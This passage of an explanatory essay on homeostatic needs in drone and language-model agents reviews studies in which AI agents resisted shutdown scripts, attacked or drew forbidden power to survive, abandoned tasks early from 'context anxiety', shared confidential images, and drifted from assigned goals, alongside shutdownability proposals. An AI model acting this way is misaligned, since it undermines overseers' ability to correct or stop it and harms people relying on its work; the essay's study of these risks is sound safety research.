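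A reader can check for this problem only if a paper states the penalty, the discount factor and the conditions that end a run. Of the ten driving papers reviewed in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, only one thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step.

### Would an agent protect its original goal?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect their goals and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. If he is right, an agent should resist goal drift. Suppose a drone values photographs at 10 points each. It predicts that it will take five more if its goal stays the same, but only three if its goal shifts towards charging. The shift would lower its score under its present goal by 20 points, so it has a reason to avoid whatever would cause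 the shift.

This argument applies only if the agent can predict how its own goal might change, judges that future by its present goal, and has some action that affects the outcome. The flood drone meets none of these conditions. The update rule changes the ratings in its table after every move, and the drone can't refuse an update or compare its present table with a future one. Need could therefore distort the drone's values without the drone resisting.

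A more capable agent might notice that low-battery flights were skewing its ratings and correct for them. But the same ability could make drift harder to undo. Once its goal had shifted towards charging, the agent would judge the operator's repair by the new goal and might try to prevent it. By Omohundro's argument, such an agent has a reason to protect whatever goal it has at the time, even if its designer chose a different one.

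Seeking resources isn't by itself a sign of drift. A drone whose only goal is to photograph people still needs charge to reach them, but the charge has value only while the drone can still use it, as in the three-cell example. An operator can therefore test for drift by letting the drone choose between a photograph and more charge on the last step of the mission, when the choice affects nothing else. A drone that values charge only as a means will take the photograph.

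## Language-model agents that are told they are running low

Engineers now also build agents around large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. At each step, a program describes the agent's situation and possible actions in text, the model writes a reply, and the program carries out the action named in it. If such a model flew the flood drone, it would receive the battery level as a line of text such as "Battery: 30%".

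The model's weights usually stay fixed while the agent works, so a low battery can't change them the way it can change the drone's table of ratings. It can affect only the model's reply and, through that reply, the text the model reads later. This text is the model's *context*, and it includes earlier readings, replies and notes. The battery reading is an input to the policy, but no designer has chosen how strongly the model should respond to it. The response comes from patterns in the training text and from the later training that turned the model into an assistant.

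An operator can run the recharge test on such an agent in two ways. Starting a new conversation with a full battery restores the original behaviour, apart from chance variation, because the weights haven't changed. Setting the gauge back to 100% in the same conversation may not restore it, because the low-battery episode is still in the context. The episode can affect later conversations only if the agent carries notes into them or a company later trains the model on the transcript.

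### Two agents, 20 units of energy and no food

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes the best-known test of a language model's response to low energy. The test is adapted from Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents gather food, and runs on a simulated grid of 30 by 30 cells. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to produce offspring, and gains 50 from each piece of food. If it runs out of energy, it dies and leaves the grid. It can give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt lists these rules but doesn't give the agent any goal, including survival.

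In the harshest version, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stays put lasts about 20 steps, and killing the other adds at most 20 more. The table shows how often agents attacked or shared energy, with and without the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added to the standard prompt.

| Model | Attacked, standard | Attacked, "game" | Shared, standard | Shared, "game" |
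|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but it was almost certainly six for each model and prompt. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages are also consistent with six trials. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, shared an average of 0.333 times with a standard deviation of 0.816, which is what one trial with two shares and five with none would produce.

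GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials with the standard prompt and in one of six with the game sentence. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. The paper's text also reverses the Gemini 2.5 Flash results, reporting no attacks under the standard prompt when the table shows none under the game prompt.

Masumori and Ikegami call these results the first empirical evidence of "genuine survival instincts" in such agents. But they ran no two-agent trials at high energy, so the experiment can't show that low energy caused the attacks. In a larger simulation with food, GPT-4o agents attacked only occasionally and shared often. Scarcity may explain the difference, but the simulation also differed in the number of agents and the chance to reproduce. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, although GPT-4.1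 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent trials.

### A survival instinct or a role

The model may just have been continuing a story. The prompt contains a statement that agents can die, a list of each agent's parents and descendants, and a request for the agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings". One agent apologised to its neighbour before attacking. A model trained on many stories about desperate people could write such a scene without having any lasting preference for staying in operation.

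Masumori and Ikegami accept part of this explanation, since they trace the behaviour to survival reasoning in human writing. They also replaced "attack and kill" with "attack" and saw similar behaviour. That makes it less likely that the word "kill" prompted the attacks, but the rest of the scene stayed the same.

The game sentence doesn't show whether GPT-4o was playing a role or valued survival. It may have changed the role, or it may have led a model that valued survival to treat the danger as unreal. A better test would keep the wording fixed and compare 20 units of energy with 200. It's also unclear whose survival is at stake. When an agent dies, the program removes a character from the grid, but the model keeps running. If the same model played both characters, as seems likely, an attack did nothing to preserve the model.

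Whatever explains the attacks, they aren't goal drift, because the agents had no assigned goal to depart from.

In a separate experiment, Masumori and Ikegami assigned agents the goal of going north and collecting a treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time, and GPT-4o mini complied half the time. When the prompt included a warning that agents would have to cross poison and would "die soon", compliance fell to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in 83% of trials.

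This test varied a lethal obstacle rather than energy, and it may not have set survival against the task. The three models with full compliance advanced an average of 6.7 steps through the poison, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path to the same treasure. The poison probably killed them before they reached the treasure, in which case "compliance" only meant entering the poison. An agent that expected to die on the way could refuse to enter and still have the treasure as its goal, so the result shows that behaviour changed under threat but doesn't establish that the goal changed.

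### Changing the energy supply

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, compared scarce energy with plentiful energy. Four agents, all run by the same model, each used one unit of power per turn in a 13-turn simulation. Agents could draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or take 10 from a power grid that the prompt described as forbidden because it supplied hospitals and homes. In the scarce condition, all four could survive if each took 2.5 units from the shared battery. In the other two conditions, they started with enough power to last the whole simulation.

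Five of the 11 models changed their use of the forbidden grid significantly as energy became scarcer. Agents run by Qwen 2.5 72B used it on 37% of turns when power was plentiful and 60% when it was scarce. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used it in any condition.

This is better evidence that scarcity can change what a language-model agent does, including whether it obeys a prohibition. It isn't evidence of a new goal, because the prompt made survival the agents' primary goal from the start. Scarcity explains only part of the rule-breaking, since the Qwen agents often took forbidden power when they didn't need it.

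Mohammadi and Yavari then added two more internal state variables, guilt and satisfaction. Using the forbidden grid raised guilt, and giving power to another agent raised satisfaction. When either variable passed a threshold, the program added a sentence to the context, such as a statement that the agent felt strong guilt and an impulse to put things right. The added text is a motivational gate that changes the agent's choices without training the model.

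Under scarcity, Qwen 2.5 72B used the grid about 31 times per simulation without these sentences and 6.9 times with them. It used the grid 20.8 times when similar moral and emotional instructions were in the prompt from the start. This was the only one of six comparisons, across two models and three energy levels, in which the added sentences worked clearly better than fixed instructions. With plentiful energy, the fixed instructions worked better for both models. When the program also stored each episode of guilt in the agent's memory, the agents broke the rule less often than with fixed instructions in five of the six comparisons. A past internal state can therefore affect later choices through a written note, without any change to the model's weights.

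### Later tests of self-preservation

The models in the two energy experiments are all out of date, and there seems to be no published repeat of either experiment on current ones. More recent studies mostly vary something other than energy. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives a model the same decision twice, once as a system facing replacement and once as the proposed replacement. The benchmark counts a self-preserving reversal if the model recommends keeping the old system in the first role and installing the new one in the second. This design includes the comparison that the two-agent test lacked, but it varies the agent's role instead of its energy.

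The prompt in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) makes role-play harder to rule out. The model has to choose between two strategies and write both the thoughts it would show users and "true inner thoughts" that nobody will see. A second model then marks the answer as self-preserving if either final decision includes an action or statement that serves the first model's survival. The first model could get that mark by inventing a character with a secret, which the instructions seem to encourage.

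*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reaches a similar view of two other studies, in which models acted to avoid being replaced or having their values changed. Both studies relied on artificial crises, so their results can't yet distinguish self-preservation from simpler patterns of behaviour that the scenario triggers. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that such behaviour can follow from an ordinary goal and the available actions, without any animal-like drive to survive. The behaviour would still matter to an operator, because an agent that avoids shutdown to finish a delivery is as hard to switch off as one that wants to survive.

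### A robot with a failing dock

Language models have also run real robots on low batteries. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, tested models on a small wheeled robot that delivered items around an office. Each model could drive the robot, take photographs, send messages, check the battery and return to the charging dock. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people steering the same robot.

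During early development, the robot's dock malfunctioned while its battery was running down. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was controlling the robot, at first reported the failed attempts and suggested checking the dock. After many more failures, it wrote pages of melodrama, including a mock therapy session and a musical about docking.

The printed log contains little evidence that falling charge drove this escalation. The battery reads 19% in both the sober early reports and the musical, and the voltage and current don't change either. But the context had filled up with repeated requests to dock, failures and increasingly strange replies, and the model was probably continuing that pattern. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the episode with newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

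The incident inspired Sharrock and colleagues to run a deliberate test. They made models believe that the battery was low and the charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in exchange for information from a laptop showing a confidential document. Claude Opus 4.1 shared an image. GPT-5 declined to share pictures or text but revealed where the laptop was.

Neither result shows that low charge made the models less careful with confidential material. Sharrock and colleagues suggest that Claude may not have recognised the material as confidential. They don't report any trials with a full battery and a working charger, or say how many trials they ran. The printed exchanges don't include the offer to fix the charger, and GPT-5's reply presents the location as a way to help someone close the laptop. Either model might have responded the same way on a full battery.

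### Running out of tokens, time and money

Language-model agents without a body can also run low on resources. They have a limited budget of *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that the model reads or writes, and often a budget for searches and other tool calls. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) treats these budgets as internal state variables. After each step, the program subtracts the tokens written from the token budget, and one from the tool budget if the agent has made a successful tool call. An agent with 10 calls and 8,000 tokens left would have 9 calls and 7,500 tokens after writing 500 tokens and making one successful search.

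Showing an agent its remaining budget can help it use that budget well. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that agents that could see their remaining budget changed strategy depending on how much was left, and got better results with fewer resources. In examples with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent without this information used up its searches on a brute-force plan and failed to answer the question. The agents that could see their budget had the same goal and changed only how they pursued it, much as an ideal drone plans around its remaining charge and time.

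More capable agents aren't necessarily much better at judging whether their budget will last. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading agents in four environments. At each step, an agent had to predict a range for the budget it would still need and warn if it was unlikely to finish. The correlation between an agent's general strength and its budget awareness was only about 0.35. Lin and colleagues also report that training can improve this awareness.

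A designer can have a separate planner enforce a money budget. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that predicts whether future paid tool calls will serve the agent's purpose and keeps spending within a hard limit, without retraining the model. To track time, an agent needs a clock reading in its context or a tool that supplies one. Butter-Bench allowed 15 minutes for each complete delivery, but neither the system prompt nor the task prompt included the limit, so a model that ran late may have had no information about the deadline.

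Information about a limit can also make an agent stop too soon. A model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model, running in the company's coding agent Devin, took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near the end of its window, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated the number of tokens remaining, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

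Cognition called this "context anxiety". Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough to stop it, so the company added reminders at the end as well. Switching on a window of one million tokens but using only 200,000 worked better, and the model then behaved normally. After 180,000 tokens, an agent has filled 90% of a 200,000-token window but only 18% of the larger one.

This is close to a successful recharge test. The agent stopped taking shortcuts when the apparent shortage changed, so the behaviour depended on its condition and doesn't point to a new goal. Cognition gives no figures, but Anthropic, which makes the model, confirms in *Scaling Managed Agents* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks prematurely as it approached its limit.

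Anthropic's engineers first tried summarizing the conversation and letting the agent continue. Anthropic reports that this wasn't enough for long tasks and the agent needed a completely new context with handover notes. The problem may be fading. According to *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*, a personal blog post about Anthropic's work, it was less severe in Claude Opus 4.5, which could work through one continuous session.

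Starting a new context removes the apparent shortage, but its effects can persist through the handover notes. Cognition found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more notes near the end of its context window and sometimes left out important details when it paraphrased the task. Suppose a drone is told to photograph stranded people without flying over the hospital, but its notes mention only the photographs. The next context would start with a full token budget but an incomplete goal, so the agent could follow its notes faithfully and still violate its operator's instructions. Cognition reported worse performance when it relied on the model's notes alone, but didn't measure whether agents changed goals in this way.

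### Drift within a conversation

Direct tests of goal drift in language-model agents vary what the agent reads but not its energy level. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The agent then came under pressure from news articles and emails to pursue a competing goal, such as profit, but was never ordered to change. The drift score is how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget invested in stocks that suit the original goal. An agent that invests 80% in them without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2.

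With a plainly worded profit goal, scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, averaged over 20 runs with different random settings. With an emissions goal, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Firmly telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal lowered the scores for every model. But the pressure continued throughout these runs, so they can't show whether the agents would have returned to their goal once the pressure stopped.

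Another part of the study comes closer to the recharge test. Agents had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to their main goal of cutting emissions, then return to that goal by themselves. Some runs had no outside pressure. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its new investments in 240 runs, even after profit-seeking phases of up to 64 steps, though it sometimes failed to sell a few old stocks.

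An agent that keeps seeking profit after the temporary phase ends resembles a drone that keeps charging on a full battery. This behavior is better evidence of a changed goal than anything in the energy experiments, although the change lasts only as long as the context. The agents' own statements are also consistent with a changed goal. After runs that combined a temporary phase with later pressure, GPT-4o mini usually named a goal that differed from the one in its instructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named one that conflicted with its instructions.

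Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the temporary phase. When they replaced it with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies and actions with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense examples. This suggests models copy patterns from their own earlier behaviour. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

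Newer models resist direct pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using ten runs per experiment. Only the older GPT-4o mini showed more than minor drift over 30 steps. But when a newer model took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps, it often continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version with a temporary goal of 32 steps.

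Some of this inherited drift looks more like unfinished work than a new goal. After the temporary phase, most models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the unsuitable ones they already held. When all the money is invested, Menon and colleagues' score is the share in unsuitable stocks, so an agent that buys correctly but keeps 60% of its money in those old holdings scores 0.6. The effect also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room where agents ranked patients, most of the newer models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

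Neither study varied an agent's energy, but the copying they found suggests how a low battery could keep affecting an agent after it recharges. If a language model flew the drone to its dock thirty times at low charge, its context would contain thirty examples of choosing the dock. An operator could then set the gauge to 100% without clearing the context, put a stranded person in view and see whether the drone still flew to the dock. Comparing it with a second drone that had been instructed to dock thirty times on a full battery would show whether the low readings mattered or only the repetition.

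## Choosing a design that keeps the goal fixed

The designer of the flood drone first has to decide whether the drone should have needs. If not, its reward could count only photographs, while a separate program monitors the battery. Some researchers think machines without needs are more dangerous, while others think the greater danger is giving a machine a reason to keep itself running.

### The case for vulnerable machines

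Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019) that existing machines pursue other people's goals and have nothing of their own at stake. They proposed robots made of soft, easily damaged materials that would have to keep their bodies within safe limits. Such a robot might have an equivalent of feelings, and its choices would then matter to it.

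In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, applied this idea to empathy. They argued that a robot that recognises distress without being affected by it could behave like a sociopath. They proposed building a vulnerable robot that also responds to harm done to others.

An engineer can give a machine needs without accepting the claim about feelings. In *Interoceptive machine framework*, Candia-Rivera recommends internal regulation but writes that artificial systems have no "existential concern or lived significance". The claim that needs can make a machine helpful is easier to test than the one about feelings.

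### Feeding a partner

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated food sharing modelled on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. At each step, one agent, the Possessor, either eats or passes food to its Partner, which can't get food for itself. Each agent's energy is high or low. An agent with high energy that gets no food has a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it eats. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

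The Possessor's reward is the fall in its drive, which is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy. Yoshida and Man compared four versions. In one, the Possessor regulated only its own energy. In another, it could also see the Partner's energy. In a third, it couldn't see the Partner's energy, but its drive included the Partner's:

D = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

The fourth version combined the two additions. Seeing the Partner's need made no difference, and runs stayed short. When the reward included the Partner's drive, the Possessor shared its food and both agents lasted much longer.

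To see why, suppose the Possessor has high energy and the Partner has low energy. Passing the food gives the Possessor a 10% chance of dropping to low, which raises its expected drive on the next step by 0.1 × 2.94, or about 0.29. Eating the food leaves the Partner low, which adds nothing to the Possessor's drive in the first two versions but adds 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47 in the other two. Counting that step alone, sharing is worthwhile at any weight above 0.1.

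A selfish Possessor had no reason to share, even to keep the run going. Its reward was the fall in its own drive, so it lost no reward if the run ended while it was well fed. A Possessor that earned a point for every step of the run might have learned to feed its Partner for selfish reasons.

In a second simulation, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five cells. It also had to infer the Partner's energy from an outward "expression", a list of five numbers. Both agents produced expressions in the same way, so the Possessor could learn to decode its own and apply that decoder to the Partner's. The table shows the average number of steps the pair survived over 20 trials.

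| What the Possessor received | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded energy as an input | 342 | 295 |
| Partner's estimated drive in its reward | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

An unfed Partner that started at its set point would last about 333 steps, so the Possessor in the top row probably gave it almost no food. The partial success with an untrained decoder is harder to explain, and Yoshida and Man call it unexpected.

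These experiments show that an agent helps when another agent's need counts in its reward, but not that the helper must have needs of its own. If the Possessor's reward included only the Partner's drive, it would pass the food every time. The flood drone's 10 points for photographing a stranded person already make that person's need count, without giving the drone a need for charge. Relying on an estimate of another agent's need also adds another gauge to protect, because a Partner that only looked well fed would earn the Possessor the same reward as one that was well fed.

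### The case against self-preservation

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes making agents neutral about when people switch them off. He warns that capable agents could resist shutdown by hiding bad behaviour, manipulating their overseers, copying themselves to other servers or blocking access to their energy source. He doesn't address homeostatic robots directly, but needing charge can give a robot another reason to resist.

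Suppose a drone has a battery deficit of 60 and receives a drive-reduction reward based on the squared deficit. Recharging in six steps of ten points would earn it about 3,097 at γ = 0.9, but it would earn none of this if the operator switched it off first. A drone at its set point would lose nothing by being switched off, so the incentive to resist is strongest when the battery is low.

Supporters of artificial needs can reply that leaving out the need doesn't remove the problem, because a drone that expects to take five more photographs also loses 50 points if the operator switches it off. They can add that an agent whose reward includes human welfare has a reason to accept shutdown when continuing would hurt someone.

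That reply depends on the weights. In Yoshida and Man's formula, the Possessor's own drive counts twice as much as its Partner's. If both agents are low on energy, eating the food lowers the combined drive by 2.94 on the next step and passing it lowers the drive by 1.47, so the Possessor feeds itself first. A designer could give the Partner a larger weight, but would still have to choose the right one.

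In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether agents would resist shutdown when it matters most. The usual argument that they would is that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that an urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would go badly.

The experiments Thorstad reviews give mixed evidence. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test, researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three models how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad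 notes that nothing harmful would have followed if the models had kept working, so the results are little evidence about catastrophes.

The case against giving the flood drone a need for charge seems stronger. The drone can protect its battery without being rewarded for doing so, and the evidence for helpfulness supports rewarding it for meeting people's needs rather than its own.

### Are bounded needs safer?

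Another argument for artificial needs is that they can be satisfied. A drone with a set point of 80% charge gains nothing by going to 90%, whereas an agent rewarded for every unit of charge always gains by collecting more. The AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas has developed benchmarks based on this idea since 2024, beginning with simulated grids on which agents must balance several objectives. The benchmarks also cover diminishing returns, where each additional unit is worth less than the last.

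A bounded goal can still give an agent a reason to acquire more. Suppose a drone loses 100 points if it has no power, and each charger fails independently 10% of the time. A second charger saves it 9 points on average, a third 0.9 and a fourth 0.09. If there is no penalty for adding chargers, the drone always gains a little from another one, but with a penalty of 1 point per charger, it stops at two.

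Training can also fail to produce bounded behaviour even when the reward is bounded. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave the language models Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple text tasks without navigation. Each model had 10 trials of 100 steps per task and could see its past actions and rewards.

In one task, both models had to keep a single quantity near a target despite random changes, and they mostly succeeded. With two independent quantities, both models sometimes let one rise far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini controlled both quantities well for 41 steps and then kept adding to the second. By step 100, that quantity was 227 above its target. The penalty on that step was 2,270 points, while each unit added earned only 1 point. In another trial, the excess reached 10,978.

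Another task let the model divide up to 10 units per step between two totals, with diminishing returns on each. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 onwards. By the benchmark's formula, it earned about 254 points from the two totals over the whole trial, while equal final totals would have earned about 337. The separate penalty for imbalance had reached 460 points per step by the end.

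The models' behaviour lowered their scores, so they weren't exploiting a flaw in the reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible causes, including a habit of copying earlier actions, which may also explain the drift in the simulated investment fund. They chose the printed trials to illustrate failures and give no overall failure rates, and both models are now old. The experiment still shows that a bounded target doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour, so a charger that cuts off at 80% is a more reliable safeguard than a reward for stopping there.

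### Six design decisions and their costs

The drone should receive its internal state as an input so that it can learn different ratings for low and full charge. This requires more experience, but the drone doesn't have to learn everything about its battery because, as Yoshida and colleagues point out, an agent can know how its internal state will change without knowing where resources are.

The designer can use this knowledge to shrink the table. Suppose every action, including hovering, uses 1% of the battery, and the reserve is 10%. The drone's spare moves are the smaller of these two numbers:

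charge − reserve − moves needed to get home

moves left in the mission − moves needed to get home

Replacing ten levels each of charge and time with ten levels of spare moves cuts the table from 200,000 entries to 20,000. This loses some information if hovering uses less energy than flying, because charge and time then no longer run down at the same rate.

The designer should also **keep energy limits out of the task reward**. Candia-Rivera proposes that internal stability act as a hard limit, but his formula for choosing actions averages stability with predicted risk and curiosity. A large enough gain in curiosity can therefore outweigh a loss of stability, just as a large task reward can outweigh his penalty. Neither can override a separate program that checks whether the drone has enough charge to get home. This check leaves some energy unused, and each extra 10 points of reserve shortens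 the flight by ten moves. If the drone needs help learning about charge, potential-based shaping can provide it without changing the best policy.

Any motivational gate should **have a fixed maximum effect**. If it adds at most 2 points to the score of the homeward move, it can reverse the order of two moves rated 1 point apart, but never two rated 5 points apart. A capped gate may be too weak in an emergency, so the drone still needs the hard limit. It's safer not to let need change the temperature, because need could reasonably raise or lower it. *Interoceptive machine framework* describes a cautious version, in which need reduces random choice, and a searching version, in which need increases it.

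**Updates made in severe need** require separate treatment. Freezing learning whenever charge is very low keeps those experiences out of the table, but it also prevents the drone from learning how to act at low charge. It is better to have the drone tag every move with its charge and time, so the operator can later train one copy of the table on all the records and another without those from severe need. If the two copies choose differently on a full battery, the low-charge records are affecting decisions they shouldn't. This method requires twice the training and enough flights to fill both tables.

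The drone must not be able to **change its gauge or clock**. Removing battery charge from the reward removes one motive for tampering but leaves another, because a false reading of 80% would let the drone fly past its energy limit and take more photographs. A second meter can measure the energy leaving the battery. If that meter shows that 60 of 100 units have been used but the gauge reads 80%, the drone should use the lower estimate of 40% and go home.

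The second meter adds weight and false alarms. If each meter has a typical error of 3 percentage points, the two will differ by more than 10 points on about one check in 55, even when both work. A separate clock needs similar protection, and the learner should have no command to reset it.

Finally, **the penalty for running flat must be larger than the penalty for continuing**. The drone's original reward deducts 1 point for every move without a photograph, so a drone that expects to find nobody in its last 20 moves would save 20 points by ending the mission. A fixed deadline already makes time scarce, so the designer can drop that deduction. The penalty for running flat then only has to reflect how bad a crash is. If it is 200 points, a 5% risk of a crash on a detour cancels out the reward for one photograph, but if it is 2,000 points, a 0.5% risk is enough, and the drone may become too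 cautious to be useful.

### Preferences only between missions of equal length

Without the deduction, a longer mission is better for the drone because it can take more photographs. Thornley proposes removing any preference about length. Under *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST, an agent can prefer one 50-minute mission to another, but has no preference between a 50-minute mission and a 30-minute one. Thornley counts an agent as lacking a preference if it chooses between the options at random.

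Under POST, the drone prefers a 50-minute mission with eleven photographs to one with ten, but has no preference between either of these and a 30-minute mission with six. Ordinary scores can't produce this pattern. If the missions with six and ten photographs had the same score, the mission with eleven would score higher than both, so the drone would prefer it to the 30-minute mission.

Real missions have uncertain lengths. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule he calls Neutrality+, under which the agent compares results at each possible length but ignores how likely each length is. Suppose an operator may recall the drone after 30 minutes or let it fly for 50. The drone could block the recall signal, but would then take one fewer photograph.

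| | Photographs in 30 minutes | Photographs in 50 minutes | Chance of 50 minutes | Average | Sum used by Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the signal alone | 6 | 10 | 50% | 8.0 | 16 |
| Block the signal | 5 | 9 | 95% | 8.8 | 14 |

A drone that maximises its average would block the signal. A drone that follows Neutrality+ wouldn't, because blocking lowers the result at both lengths.

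To train such agents, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing the same length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested it on larger networks and held-out grids. The agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. For a coin of value c, the reward is:

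r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, k is the number of available lengths, a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length, and m is the most it could collect at that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, choosing the same length on the second run as on the first multiplies the reward by 0.95, while switching multiplies it by 1.05. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time.

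On the held-out grids, the two kinds of trained agent collected 74% and 75% of the coins available at the lengths they chose, scores 11% and 18% higher than those of agents with an ordinary reward. Their neutrality scores were 0.75 and 0.77, where 1 means an even split between the lengths. A language model choosing from five written options scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. These results show that the method can train the intended choices in small tasks, but the agents had no realistic way to resist an operator.

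Thorstad objects that neutrality wastes useful time. In one of Cullen and colleagues' examples, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 on a short run or a coin worth 4 on a long one. A neutral agent averages 3, while an agent that always chooses the long run gets 4. If the larger coin were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100. With two possible run lengths, a neutral agent that does its best at each can lose up to half the available reward, and it can lose more if there are more lengths. Thornley answers that Neutrality+ still leaves room for useful work, because the agent tries to do well at every length.

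POST also shows the problem with penalising elapsed time. The time penalty in Shan and colleagues' reward deducts a total of about 24 points from every 400-step mission and 96 from every 800-step mission, before discounting. This total depends only on the mission's length, so the penalty can't help the agent choose between missions of equal length and only favours shorter ones. A designer who wants a neutral agent should drop the penalty and give the agent the time left as an input, as Cullen and colleagues do.

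If a drained battery counts as shutdown, a POST drone has no preference between crashing after 20 minutes and landing safely after 50. The designer should let the mission clock or the operator determine the mission's length, and count a crashed drone as still on its mission, earning nothing, until the mission ends. A crash is then a bad outcome within a mission of a given length, so the drone has a reason to avoid it.

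### A specification for the survey drone

The flood drone is too simple to manipulate its operator, so it doesn't need POST training. It needs a recall command that works outside the learner, and it must not learn to avoid being recalled. Suppose flying on from a street is worth 20 points and the operator recalls half the drones that reach it. If the learner treats a recall as the end of the mission, with no more points to earn, its estimate of the street's value falls to 10 and it learns to avoid the street. If it treats the recall as a training cut-off and still counts the points expected from flying on, the estimate stays at 20.

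| Part of the drone | Setting |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Position and spare moves |
| Reward | 10 per photograph, 0 for other moves, −100 for landing away from a dock, −200 for running flat |
| Discount factor | 1, because the mission has a fixed end |
| Signal | M = 1 − (spare moves)/20, kept between 0 and 1 |
| Gate | Adds 2M to the score of the homeward move and changes nothing else |
| Hard limit | Blocks any move that would leave too little charge or time to get home, with a 10% charge reserve |
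| Learning | Only at the dock, from records tagged with charge and time |
| Gauge and clock | Read-only, with a second meter on the battery |
| Recall | Overrides the learner, which treats it as a training cut-off |

The signal uses the scarcer of battery level and time, not their sum. Suppose the drone has 30% charge and 20 moves left, and is 12 cells from its dock. It has 8 spare moves by either measure, so M is 0.6 and the gate adds 1.2 points to the homeward move.

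If a person is waiting 3 cells farther out, the drone can fly there, hover for one step to take the photograph and return in 15 moves, landing with 11% charge and one move to spare. At a temperature of 1, the gate lowers the chance of flying out from 99% to 98% if the ratings in the table are 9 for the outward move and 4 for the homeward move, and from 62% to 33% if they are 4.5 and 4. The hard limit would stop the drone after 4 cells whatever the ratings.

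The gate may be unnecessary, since the table can already learn different ratings for different numbers of spare moves. The operator should train and test one version without it, and keep the gate only if it improves results.

### Sweeping battery and time, then restoring both

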